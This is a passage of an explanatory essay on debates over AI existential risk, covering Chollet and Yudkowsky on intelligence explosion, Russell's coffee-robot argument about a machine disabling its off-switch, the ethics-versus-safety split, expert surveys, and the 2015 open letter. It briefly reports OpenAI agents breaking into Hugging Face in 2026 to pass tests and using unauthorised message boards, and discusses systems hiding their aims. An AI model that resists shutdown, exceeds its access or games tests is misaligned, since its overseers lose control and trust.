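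Yudkowsky replied to Chollet's second and third steps that Einstein had the same kind of brain as everybody else, so his life tells us little about a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster. He added that Chollet's reasoning would also seem to show that humans can't be much more capable than chimpanzees. He also pointed out that AlphaGo Zero, a new version of DeepMind's program, had just surpassed human knowledge of Go after playing against itself for three days.

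The first reply is convincing, but Go is a poor guide to most of the problems a superintelligence would have to solve. A program that knows the rules can play any number of practice games identical to the real one and find out immediately who won each. This kind of training isn't possible in medicine or diplomacy. Chollet was right that a mind needs an environment to learn from, and in many fields that environment responds slowly.

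They disagreed most directly about the fifth step. Yudkowsky pointed out that world output has grown exponentially despite every bottleneck. He broadly accepted that science had not sped up recently, but he blamed human bureaucracy and did not expect a single machine to have the same trouble. He gave no evidence for this. If the cause is instead that discoveries get harder to make, a machine would run into the same difficulty. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, disputed Chollet's facts in *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017). He thought that science had been accelerating because each generation uses its discoveries to build better tools. He added that a large enough simulated population of average people, running faster than real ones, would speed it up further.

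Barak still thought Chollet was right about a good deal. In his view, intelligence alone rarely explains why someone has changed history, and thinking of algorithms as a new species is no more helpful than thinking of the weather as a god. He wanted researchers to check that software stays within set limits, whether it is an AI system or Windows 10.

Chollet's bottlenecks are real, but they don't make an intelligence explosion impossible. He wrote that human brains had never been an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might be 50 times faster. The right number could be much lower, but Chollet's claim holds only if it is close to one. The economists' estimates from 2026 leave the question open, since they could not establish whether AI contributed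 enough to AI research to sustain an acceleration.

Chollet's statement that AI systems are "hyper specialized" has held up less well, now that one model can write software and discuss a contract. In 2019 he designed a set of puzzles, later called ARC-AGI-1, to measure how well a system handles problems it hasn't seen before. AI systems eventually passed. In a 2025 comment on Willison's website, he called the test the simplest possible one of its kind, so that passing shows some ability to adapt, but not necessarily much. That year he also co-founded a laboratory, Ndea, to build general AI. He evidently thinks such a machine is possible, and his objection was always to what people expected it to do next.

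### Machines without a drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador disputed the claim about motives in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in September 2019. They argued that people confuse intelligence with the urge to dominate because the two went together in our evolution, when clever primates rose in the group and had more offspring. Female orangutans, they noted, are intelligent but mostly live alone and don't seek dominance. In their view, intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, and because machines have not gone through natural selection, they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one.

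*The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical paper on AI and natural selection, states the optimists' conclusion that people might have reason to fear an intelligence that evolved in a distant galaxy, but not one they made themselves.

When LeCun posted the article on Facebook, Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. The robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to do this, because pressing the button helps it complete its assigned task. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot, and LeCun and Zador's point about evolution doesn't affect it.

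LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it mattered only in a fantasy world where people were clever enough to build a superintelligence yet "ridiculously stupid" enough to give it a bad objective with no safeguards. Cars without brakes would also kill people, he wrote, which is why nobody builds them. Zador added that attacking people would be a strange way to get coffee, since they would fight back. He compared this approach to solving X + Y = 4 with 642 and −638.

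Zador had found a real gap in Russell's claim that the robot would press the button however small the chance of a shutdown, which is true only if pressing it has no downside. The chess robot left its switch alone when a shutdown was unlikely and disabling the switch took time. A risk of retaliation would have the same effect. But people become less able to retaliate as a machine gets stronger, so Zador's answer works best for weaker machines, which worry people least.

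Russell replied to LeCun that companies were already using bad objectives. Facebook had chosen what to show billions of people by predicting what they would click on. LeCun said Facebook had dropped that objective years earlier, and offered this as proof that people correct their mistakes. Russell thought the episode proved his own point, since a very powerful system had been running with the wrong goal. Both described the events accurately, but they disagreed about whether someone would always be able to make the correction.

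Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, tried to sum up the exchange by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. With a population of eight billion, the remaining 0.1 per cent amounts to eight million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later. LeCun might reasonably say that the true risk is far below 0.1 per cent, but no one in the debate offered a method for estimating it.

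Later events have supported Russell's view of where such behaviour comes from. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had no evolved urge to conquer anything, and seem to have been looking for a better way to pass their tests. LeCun and Zador's argument from evolution may also be less reassuring than they thought. According to Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warn that AI systems that can evolve could become dangerous long before they reach human-level intelligence.

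LeCun has kept his position and made it more specific. In 2022 he proposed a design for intelligent machines in which some objectives are fixed and others can be trained. The fixed objectives would serve as safeguards, but engineers still have to work out which ones would rule out harm.

### Leaving safety to the engineers

LeCun's remark about brakes reflected his general view of how technology becomes safe. He wrote that early airliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts, and that engineers fixed both. In his exchange with Russell, he gave several reasons to expect the same with AI. Each reason has a difficulty, and other participants pointed out some of these difficulties.

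| LeCun's reason for confidence | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on | Many useful jobs, such as running a business, never end |
| Designers can add safeguards to the objective | There may be too many possible harms to list |
| People can change the objective when something goes wrong | A capable machine may have a reason to prevent the change |
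| Any machine is open to physical attack | Somebody has to notice the danger in time and find every copy |
| A machine built only to stop a dangerous one will beat it | The defender could also have a badly chosen goal |

Several imperfect safeguards can still be very effective together. If five safeguards each fail one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all five fail together only once in 100,000 times. But if there is a 1 per cent chance of something that defeats all of them at once, such as a system that can hide its aims until nobody can stop it, the total risk is slightly more than 1 per cent. Adding a sixth safeguard of the same kind would hardly help. Engineers of bridges and aircraft also worry about common causes of failure, but an AI system might actively look for them.

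Brooks expected plenty of warning, writing in 2017 that people would have to deal with merely annoying machines, and would learn from them, long before anyone built an evil superintelligence. Engineers can learn from small failures only if they notice them and are willing to slow down. The Hugging Face attack was a warning of the kind Brooks expected, but OpenAI had not prevented it even though the agents had earlier used unauthorised message boards.

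Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz took a position between LeCun's and Russell's. Dietterich was president of the AAAI in 2015, and Horvitz, a former president, had chaired the panel that doubted an intelligence explosion in 2009. That January they wrote a guest post, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, for a computing research group. They developed their view in *Rise of Concerns about AI* (2015), a viewpoint for the main American computing society's journal. They expected AI to save many thousands of lives on the roads and in hospitals, and named five classes of risk, which WinBuzzer reproduced. Roughly explained, they were:

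- Bugs: ordinary programming errors, in systems that people trust with their lives.
- Cybersecurity: attacks on AI systems, or attacks that use them.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice": a system that follows an instruction literally, like the enchanted broom in the story, which won't stop fetching water.
- Shared autonomy: failures when a person and a machine pass control to each other, for example in a partly automated car.
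- Socioeconomic impacts: effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth.

In 2009 Horvitz's panel had wanted researchers to reassure the public. Six years later he and Dietterich still judged the risk to be small and thought that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction. But Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns* quotes them as saying that computer scientists should keep investigating any way of losing control of machine intelligence, even if the risks were "very small and far in the future".

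This was sensible advice that didn't depend on settling any of the other arguments. A little research is cheap, so even a sceptic can support it. The advice was less useful for deciding how much to spend, or whether a company should ever delay a system because of risks it can't yet measure. The question of delay hardly arose when Dietterich and Horvitz were writing.

### Harms that were already happening

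Kate Crawford, who studied the social effects of technology at Microsoft Research, was less interested in whether the forecasts were correct than in the discrimination that programmers were already building into their systems. In a June 2016 *New York Times* article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", she called worry about an existential threat a distraction from this discrimination. One example was software that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend, which the news organisation ProPublica had found was about twice as likely to wrongly label black defendants high-risk as white defendants. Crawford suggested that affluent white men might see a superintelligent predator as the greatest danger because they faced few others.

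In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, published "There is a blind spot in AI research" in *Nature*. They argued that developers relied too much on complying with the law, building values into designs and conducting thought experiments, and that hardly anyone studied what happened to people after a system went into use. One of their examples was a list the Chicago police used to identify people at high risk of gun violence. A study found that the list had not reduced violence, but that the police had become more likely to arrest the people on it. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to examine such effects at every stage, with help from sociologists, lawyers and the communities concerned.

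A perfectly aligned machine wouldn't have solved the problem in Chicago, because the harm came from what the police did with the list. Crawford and Calo were therefore right that alignment research leaves out much. But they needed separate evidence to show that work on superintelligence reduces the attention paid to policing.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this claim. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the subject would differ. Participants then rated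 outcomes including existential risks and immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on average ratings. The number in brackets is a P value adjusted for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a value under 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

| What participants rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
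| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but didn't reliably make them less worried about anything else. Only the May result for impact points towards distraction. After adjustment for multiple tests, it narrowly missed the usual threshold, and the effect disappeared in the larger June experiment. The adjustment was important because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests at the 5 per cent level, one would expect three or four to succeed by chance even if the headlines had no effect. In every group in June, participants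 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can worry about only one AI risk at a time. However, the participants read five headlines and answered questions straight away, while Crawford was mainly complaining about researchers and the technology industry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Testing that would require comparing budgets, staff and laws over several years.

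Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument formally and found gaps in it. One premise is that talk of extinction lets technology executives dominate public policy. Swoboda and colleagues pointed out that academics, politicians and civil society groups had also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, in 2023. Greater investment in AI could also pay for work on both present harms and extinction risk. But the critics' suspicion has some basis, since a company that warns of future catastrophe may look responsible while it avoids questions about its present products. Sceptics can have financial motives too. Yampolskiy compares AI developers who dismiss the danger with tobacco companies that told the public cigarettes were safe.

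By the 2020s the argument had become a quarrel between two groups, usually called "AI ethics" and "AI safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) recorded the complaints on both sides in *Views on AI aren't binary*. The ethics group thought that the safety group came from a narrow, privileged background and took money and influence from more urgent work. The safety group thought that the ethics group dismissed catastrophic risks with insults instead of arguments. Yet neither group trusted technology companies to regulate themselves, and both supported many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues also objected to calling bias a "near-term" problem, since it will persist for the foreseeable future, and to using "safety" only for extinction, since a wrongful arrest is also a matter of safety for the person arrested.

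A recent survey suggests that experts don't divide neatly into these groups. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who each chose the three most worrying of 24 risks for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent, disinformation with 22.1 per cent and dangerous capabilities in AI systems with 21.6 per cent. No single risk dominated, though a five-year horizon favours harms that have already begun.

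## What surveys of AI researchers found and how they were used

People on both sides of the argument about superintelligence made claims to officials about what most experts believed. Their evidence came mainly from three surveys conducted between 2012 and 2016, and the organisers of each had some stake in the result. Bostrom helped run the first. Oren Etzioni, who thought Bostrom's warnings were exaggerated, ran the second. Several of the researchers who ran the third worked at Bostrom's institute.

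### The three surveys

Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent their questionnaire to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on general AI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that a machine existed that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that science continued without major disruption. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075.

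Respondents then estimated what would happen once the machine existed. The median estimate was a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years, and a 75 per cent chance within thirty. For the long-run effect on humanity, they gave an average probability of 18 per cent to an existential catastrophe and another 13 per cent to an outcome that was bad on balance.

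The main weakness is the sample, because 72 of the 170 responses came from attendees of general AI conferences, most of whom believe that general AI is worth building now. This group's median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years was 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent among the most-cited authors. The two conference groups together put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about 36 per cent, while the other two groups put it at about 20 per cent. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, complained that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts in AI.

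Sceptics may also have chosen not to respond. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, called the questionnaire biased and refused to fill it in. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers, too few to show whether sceptics were underrepresented. Two of the three gave earlier dates than most of their group had given. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 41 per cent of 123 people had said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 4 per cent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said that the probability of a less demanding form of machine intelligence would never reach 50 per cent.

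Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, asked a single question, which the AAAI sent in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for long and significant contributions to the field. He gave a version of Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that of the 80 who answered, nobody chose the next ten years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never. He didn't ask for probabilities, so somebody who saw a 20 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would somebody who expected it in the year 3000.

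Grace, Salvatier and colleagues ran the third survey in May and June 2016 and reported it in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They questioned researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They asked about a harder test than Müller and Bostrom's: that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of this within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

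Grace and colleagues also asked about an intelligence explosion. Respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent that AI would be vastly better than humans at all tasks two years after reaching human level, and 20 per cent that there would be an explosive improvement in technology worldwide over the same two years. Twenty-nine per cent thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was likely to be broadly correct, and half thought it unlikely. The median probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 per cent.

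| | Müller and Bostrom | Etzioni | Grace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | November 2012 to May 2013 | March 2016 | May to June 2016 |
| People asked | Two conference groups, Greek AI association, 100 most-cited authors | AAAI Fellows | Authors at two machine learning conferences |
| Answers | 170 of 549 (31%) | 80 of 193 (41%) | 352 of 1,634 (21%) |
| Event | Machine does most professions as well as a typical person | Superintelligence | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people |
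| Expected date | 50% chance by 2040 | 7.5% in 10–25 years, 67.5% later, 25% never | 50% chance by 2061 |
| Chance that machines far surpass people within two years of the event | 10% (median) | Not asked | 10% (median) |
| Chance of an extremely bad outcome | 18% (mean); 8% among the most-cited authors | Not asked | 5% (median) |
| Main weakness | Enthusiasts for general AI supplied 42% of the answers | No probabilities and no question about danger | Low response, and answers depended heavily on region and wording |

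Grace and colleagues checked whether the people who didn't respond to their survey differed from those who did. Nonrespondents had been in the field somewhat longer, 11.1 years on average against 8.6, but seniority made no clear difference to the forecasts. Forecasts did differ by where respondents had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74.

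After reading an extract from Russell's argument about badly specified goals, 70 per cent of respondents said it pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, but 63 per cent thought working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in the field. These answers fit Andrew Ng's view that it was too early for useful work on the problem.

None of the three surveys included a question about a decisive strategic advantage. The 10 per cent figures concern only how suddenly AI might improve, not whether one project would keep the improvement to itself.

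### How wording moved the answers

Grace and colleagues asked some of the people in the 2016 survey to estimate when "all occupations are fully automatable", rather than when machines could do every task. Both questions meant that machines could do the work better and more cheaply. The date for a 50 per cent chance was 122 years away for the question about occupations, compared with 45 years for the question about tasks.

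These answers are inconsistent. If machines can do every task better than people, they can do every task in any job, so the second date shouldn't be later than the first. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something a computer might do in an afternoon, while "occupation" makes them think of a nurse or a judge. A politician could have quoted either 2061 or 2138 from the same survey as the date by which researchers thought machines would probably be able to replace people.

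The way people were asked to express their uncertainty had a smaller effect. Some gave the years by which the chance of such a machine would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent, while others gave the chance of one within 10, 25 and 50 years. Both methods should reveal the same beliefs, but after adjusting for region and other differences, people who named years gave forecasts about 29 per cent shorter, or about 36 years where the other group would say 50. Nobody knew which method was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged them. Müller and Bostrom had asked only for years, which produces earlier dates.

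The choice of average also affects the forecast date. The median date in Müller and Bostrom's survey was 2040, but the mean was 2081, because their form allowed any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pull up a mean. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who ticked "never", which 16.5 per cent of respondents did for the 90 per cent mark. Including them would have made the median for that mark later than 2075. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, makes a similar point about the 2016 survey and its successors, where analysts have to use judgement both in fitting a curve to each person's answers and in combining the curves.

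For bad outcomes, the mean is higher than the median because most people give low probabilities and a few give very high ones. A 2023 survey asked 1,321 researchers for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5 per cent and their mean was 16.2 per cent. Part of the gap between Müller and Bostrom's 18 per cent and Grace and colleagues' 5 per cent therefore comes from comparing a mean with a median. Estimates also vary greatly with who is asked. In the same paper, people who came to a public event on the subject at Harvard answered nearly the same question and put the risk at around 50 per cent.

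### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Etzioni published his results in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September 2016 under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He objected to press coverage of Bostrom's book and to the book's reliance on surveys. In his own poll, 92.5 per cent of respondents answered "more than 25 years" or "never". He called anything over 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw a threat.

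Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell answered in the same magazine. Russell was one of the Fellows who had ticked "more than 25 years", and he was surprised to learn that this made him unworried. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, made three main points:

- Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had, and more than half of the most-cited authors who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome.
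- The two surveys agreed about timing. Bostrom had even written that the dates in his own survey were probably too early.
- Bostrom's argument did not depend on superintelligence being close. Most experts expect the worst of climate change to be more than 25 years away too, and nobody takes that as a reason to ignore it.

Etzioni replied on 2 November. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said his article had contributed data that nobody else had. He did not explain how respondents' estimates of when superintelligence would arrive could show whether they thought it was dangerous.

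Dafoe and Russell were right on the central point, that Etzioni's poll can't support his headline, except perhaps for the 20 people who answered "never". The poll does show that very few of the Fellows who replied expected superintelligence by 2041. The claim that the surveys agreed is also correct. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the median answers from the most-cited authors were a 50 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2050, and then a 50 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years. Anybody who held both views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

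But their own figure is weaker than it sounds. Only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15 people. If the other 71 had all been unworried, the true share would have been 15 per cent. The figure also combined catastrophe with outcomes that were bad on balance, and the average probability these respondents gave to catastrophe alone was 8 per cent. They joked that Etzioni might have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". This was fair as a joke about his method, but the headline would also have been a poor summary, because expecting superintelligence is not the same as thinking it inevitable.

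The 2016 survey, published in 2017, would have supported both sides. Most respondents thought an extremely bad outcome unlikely, as Etzioni said, but half put the chance at 5 per cent or more, which is a very high risk of something like human extinction. An official could use the surveys to show that concern extended beyond Bostrom's circle, but not that it was correct. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim in their own survey was to "gauge the perception", not to produce well-founded predictions.

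In its October 2016 report on AI, the White House used Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 as an example of expert opinion worth following over time. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, also drew on such surveys in his evidence to a House of Commons committee that year.

### The forecasts ten years later

AI Impacts, the research group that Grace leads, has repeated the 2016 survey three times. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, although the answers date from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, gives the date by which researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply:

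| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast barely changed in the six years before the 2022 survey. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz 2022) reported a separate survey from late 2019 that put the date at 2060. Seventeen of the 19 years' change came after the 2022 survey, and therefore mostly after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers seem not to have anticipated the new systems and to have revised their forecasts after seeing them. The puzzling effect of the question's wording also persisted. The 2024 date for automating all occupations was 2098, 56 years later than the date for all tasks.

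AI researchers' mean estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose only from about 16 per cent in 2023 to 18 per cent in 2024, though the median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when fairly few of them change their answer. Across the three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or more, just enough to make the median 10 per cent. Support for safety research grew more clearly. In 2016, 48 per cent wanted society to give it higher priority, and in 2024, 72 per cent wanted more of it. Respondents were divided over the pace of AI development, with 34 per cent preferring it to go faster and 34 per cent slower.

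Only 10 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded, half the rate of 2016. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts used to compile its list. This could have affected the results a good deal, since *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), based on interviews with 25 researchers in 2025, found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. But company researchers have more reason to believe in their products, so a survey with more of them would not necessarily be more accurate.

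The 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower achievements, and some of those dates have passed. They did well on poker, expecting a machine to play at championship level by about 2020. A program called Pluribus beat leading professionals at the six-player game in 2019. They expected a machine to write a good school history essay by 2026, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 got the top grade in 2023 on an American school history exam that includes essays. They were too optimistic about physical work. They thought a robot would fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but a robot from Berkeley set a record that year with only 30 to 40 garments an hour.

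The respondents' largest known error was in mathematics. The Putnam is a contest for university students in which the median score is often close to zero. In 2016 they forecast that a machine would match its best entrants in about 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that leading models now outscore experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and that researchers still disagree about how predictable such advances are.

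Etzioni treated 25 years as the limit of what anyone needed to consider. In 2016 the Putnam forecast lay well beyond that limit, but a machine reached the standard in nine years. This error of 25 years undermines his use of the limit, though it doesn't mean that the date for all tasks is wrong by as much, since that date depends on physical tasks such as laundry as well as on mathematics.

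## How the arguments reached officials

Between 2014 and 2017, politicians and diplomats could learn about superintelligence from a bestselling book, two famous men, an open letter, a meeting at the United Nations and a set of principles. The people who passed on the arguments changed them, usually to suit their audience.

### A book and two famous readers

*Superintelligence* sold very well for a work of academic philosophy, reaching seventeenth place on the *New York Times* list of bestselling science books in August 2014. The *Economist*'s reviewer thought the prospect of a second intelligent species deserved hard thinking, even if it seemed remote. The *Financial Times* reviewer was more alarmed and wrote that human civilisation was at stake.

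Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" and said he was inclined to favour some national or international regulation. In December Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", because a machine could redesign itself much faster than people evolve.

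Hawking summarized the intelligence explosion in a sentence or two but did not explain why a superintelligent machine would have harmful goals. Musk's comparison of AI to a demon implied malice, which Bostrom's argument does not require. Neither man repeated Bostrom's hedges about timing. Musk also called for regulation, whereas Bostrom had ended his book by recommending more analysis and a stronger research field.

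Their fame brought the subject to people who would never have read the book. But they were not independent sources on the danger, because both were advisers to the Cambridge risk centre, as CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) mentions.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute wanted support from people who built AI, so it held a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to CRASSH's *The future of artificial intelligence*, the institute organised it with the Cambridge centre, and Tallinn funded it. Researchers from universities and companies met economists, lawyers and ethicists. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) says the organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anybody's remarks without permission, so that people would speak candidly. Pueyo, the ecologist who thought the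 subject too technical, considered moves to avoid involving the public in it technocratic.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute reported that Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, one of its researchers, drafted an open letter that reflected many of the views at the conference. The organisers released it on 11 January with more than 70 signatures, and it eventually collected 11,251.

Horvitz and Selman, who had reported their colleagues' scepticism in 2009, signed. So did Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking, Musk and the three founders of DeepMind. LeCun and Etzioni also signed, though both later became prominent critics of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

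The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), committed its signatories to so little that they could all sign it. They wrote that the benefits of AI could be huge and might even include the end of disease and poverty. Their only reference to harm was the phrase "potential pitfalls", and they did not mention superintelligence or extinction. They asked for more research into making AI "robust and beneficial", and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

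A longer document with the same title came with the letter. In the version that appeared in the AAAI's magazine, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) explained that "beneficial" meant good for society and "robust" meant that the benefits were guaranteed. They thought the field had mostly studied techniques that could serve any purpose, and wanted it to consider the purpose as well. People had called such concerns "anti-AI", which the three "vigorously" contested, but a researcher could support robust and beneficial AI without seeming to attack her own profession. The word "beneficial" also leaves open who should benefit, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could accept it.

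The document divides research on robustness into four questions:

- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can somebody tamper with it?
- Control: if I built it wrong, can I fix it?

The first two are easy to confuse. An engineer might prove that a self-driving car will always stop at a red light, provided its camera identifies the light correctly. Even if the proof is correct, the car can still fail because the camera misidentifies a red light as green, or because the light is stuck on red and the car waits there all night, exactly as the engineer specified.

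Russell and his co-authors then asked the same questions about systems that might one day surpass people at most mental tasks. They treated value alignment as a question of validity, and Omohundro's argument about machines that avoid being switched off as a question of control. Verification becomes harder if a machine can rewrite itself, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out the obvious way of using a formal system to show that a similar one is reliable. They discussed the intelligence explosion last and quoted the 2009 panel's scepticism about it.

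"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that even a small chance of building superintelligent machines, if not negligible, justified work on the distant problems they might pose, just as people insure their homes against fires they do not expect. It also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

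The document does not mention the possibility that one project might overpower the rest of the world. An official who read it would have seen the alignment argument without the claim that a strategic advantage would make a mistake irreversible. This omission made the subject easier to accept and suggested an easy remedy, which was to pay for research.

### What the newspapers made of it

The BBC covered the letter under the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had asked for research to expand. CNET, a technology news site, wrote that experts had signed a letter "to protect mankind from machines".

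Headlines about the grants that followed were more sensational. Business Insider's said that Elon Musk's $10 million donation would help ensure that AI "doesn't end up killing us all". Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) said the aim was to stop AI from following the example of Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Fortune (2015) was more careful, saying that the disasters Musk had in mind were not the kind shown in Hollywood films.

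Musk and Hawking had linked AI with extinction a few months before the reporters did, and their names were a large part of why a letter about research priorities made the news. Tegmark tried to separate the research from talk of extinction. On the day the institute announced its grants, in the week a new *Terminator* film opened, he said that the danger of the Terminator scenario was that "it distracts from the real issues posed by future AI".

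### Ten million dollars

Musk had attended the conference, and within days of the letter he promised the institute $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) quotes his reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Nearly 300 teams applied, and on 1 July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 of them.

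Only about $6 million of Musk's money was available for this round. The Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. The largest award, $1.5 million, went to the Oxford and Cambridge policy centre that Bostrom would lead. The other 36 projects shared about $5.5 million, an average of roughly $150,000 each. Heather Roff, who later complained that AI researchers confused values with preferences, received $136,000 to study human control of weapons. Other grants funded Dietterich's work on systems that notice when they are in an unfamiliar situation, a study of AI's economic effects, and a project at MIRI on superintelligence.

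GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that the institute, on reviewers' advice, told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance, and that some strong applicants from leading institutions then withdrew. This may partly explain why deep learning, already the most successful approach in the field, was under-represented. Dario Amodei, who advised the foundation on the proposals, helped fill the gap a year later by co-writing "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

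The institute was willing to be more explicit about general AI in its second round of grants. In July 2018 it gave $2 million of Musk's donation to ten projects on the subject, according to *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust* (Conn, 2018).

The money helped the arguments reach officials indirectly, by paying for people who could answer a government's questions about AI. Researchers from the same small group of institutes later gave evidence to official inquiries.

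### The United Nations, by way of chemical weapons

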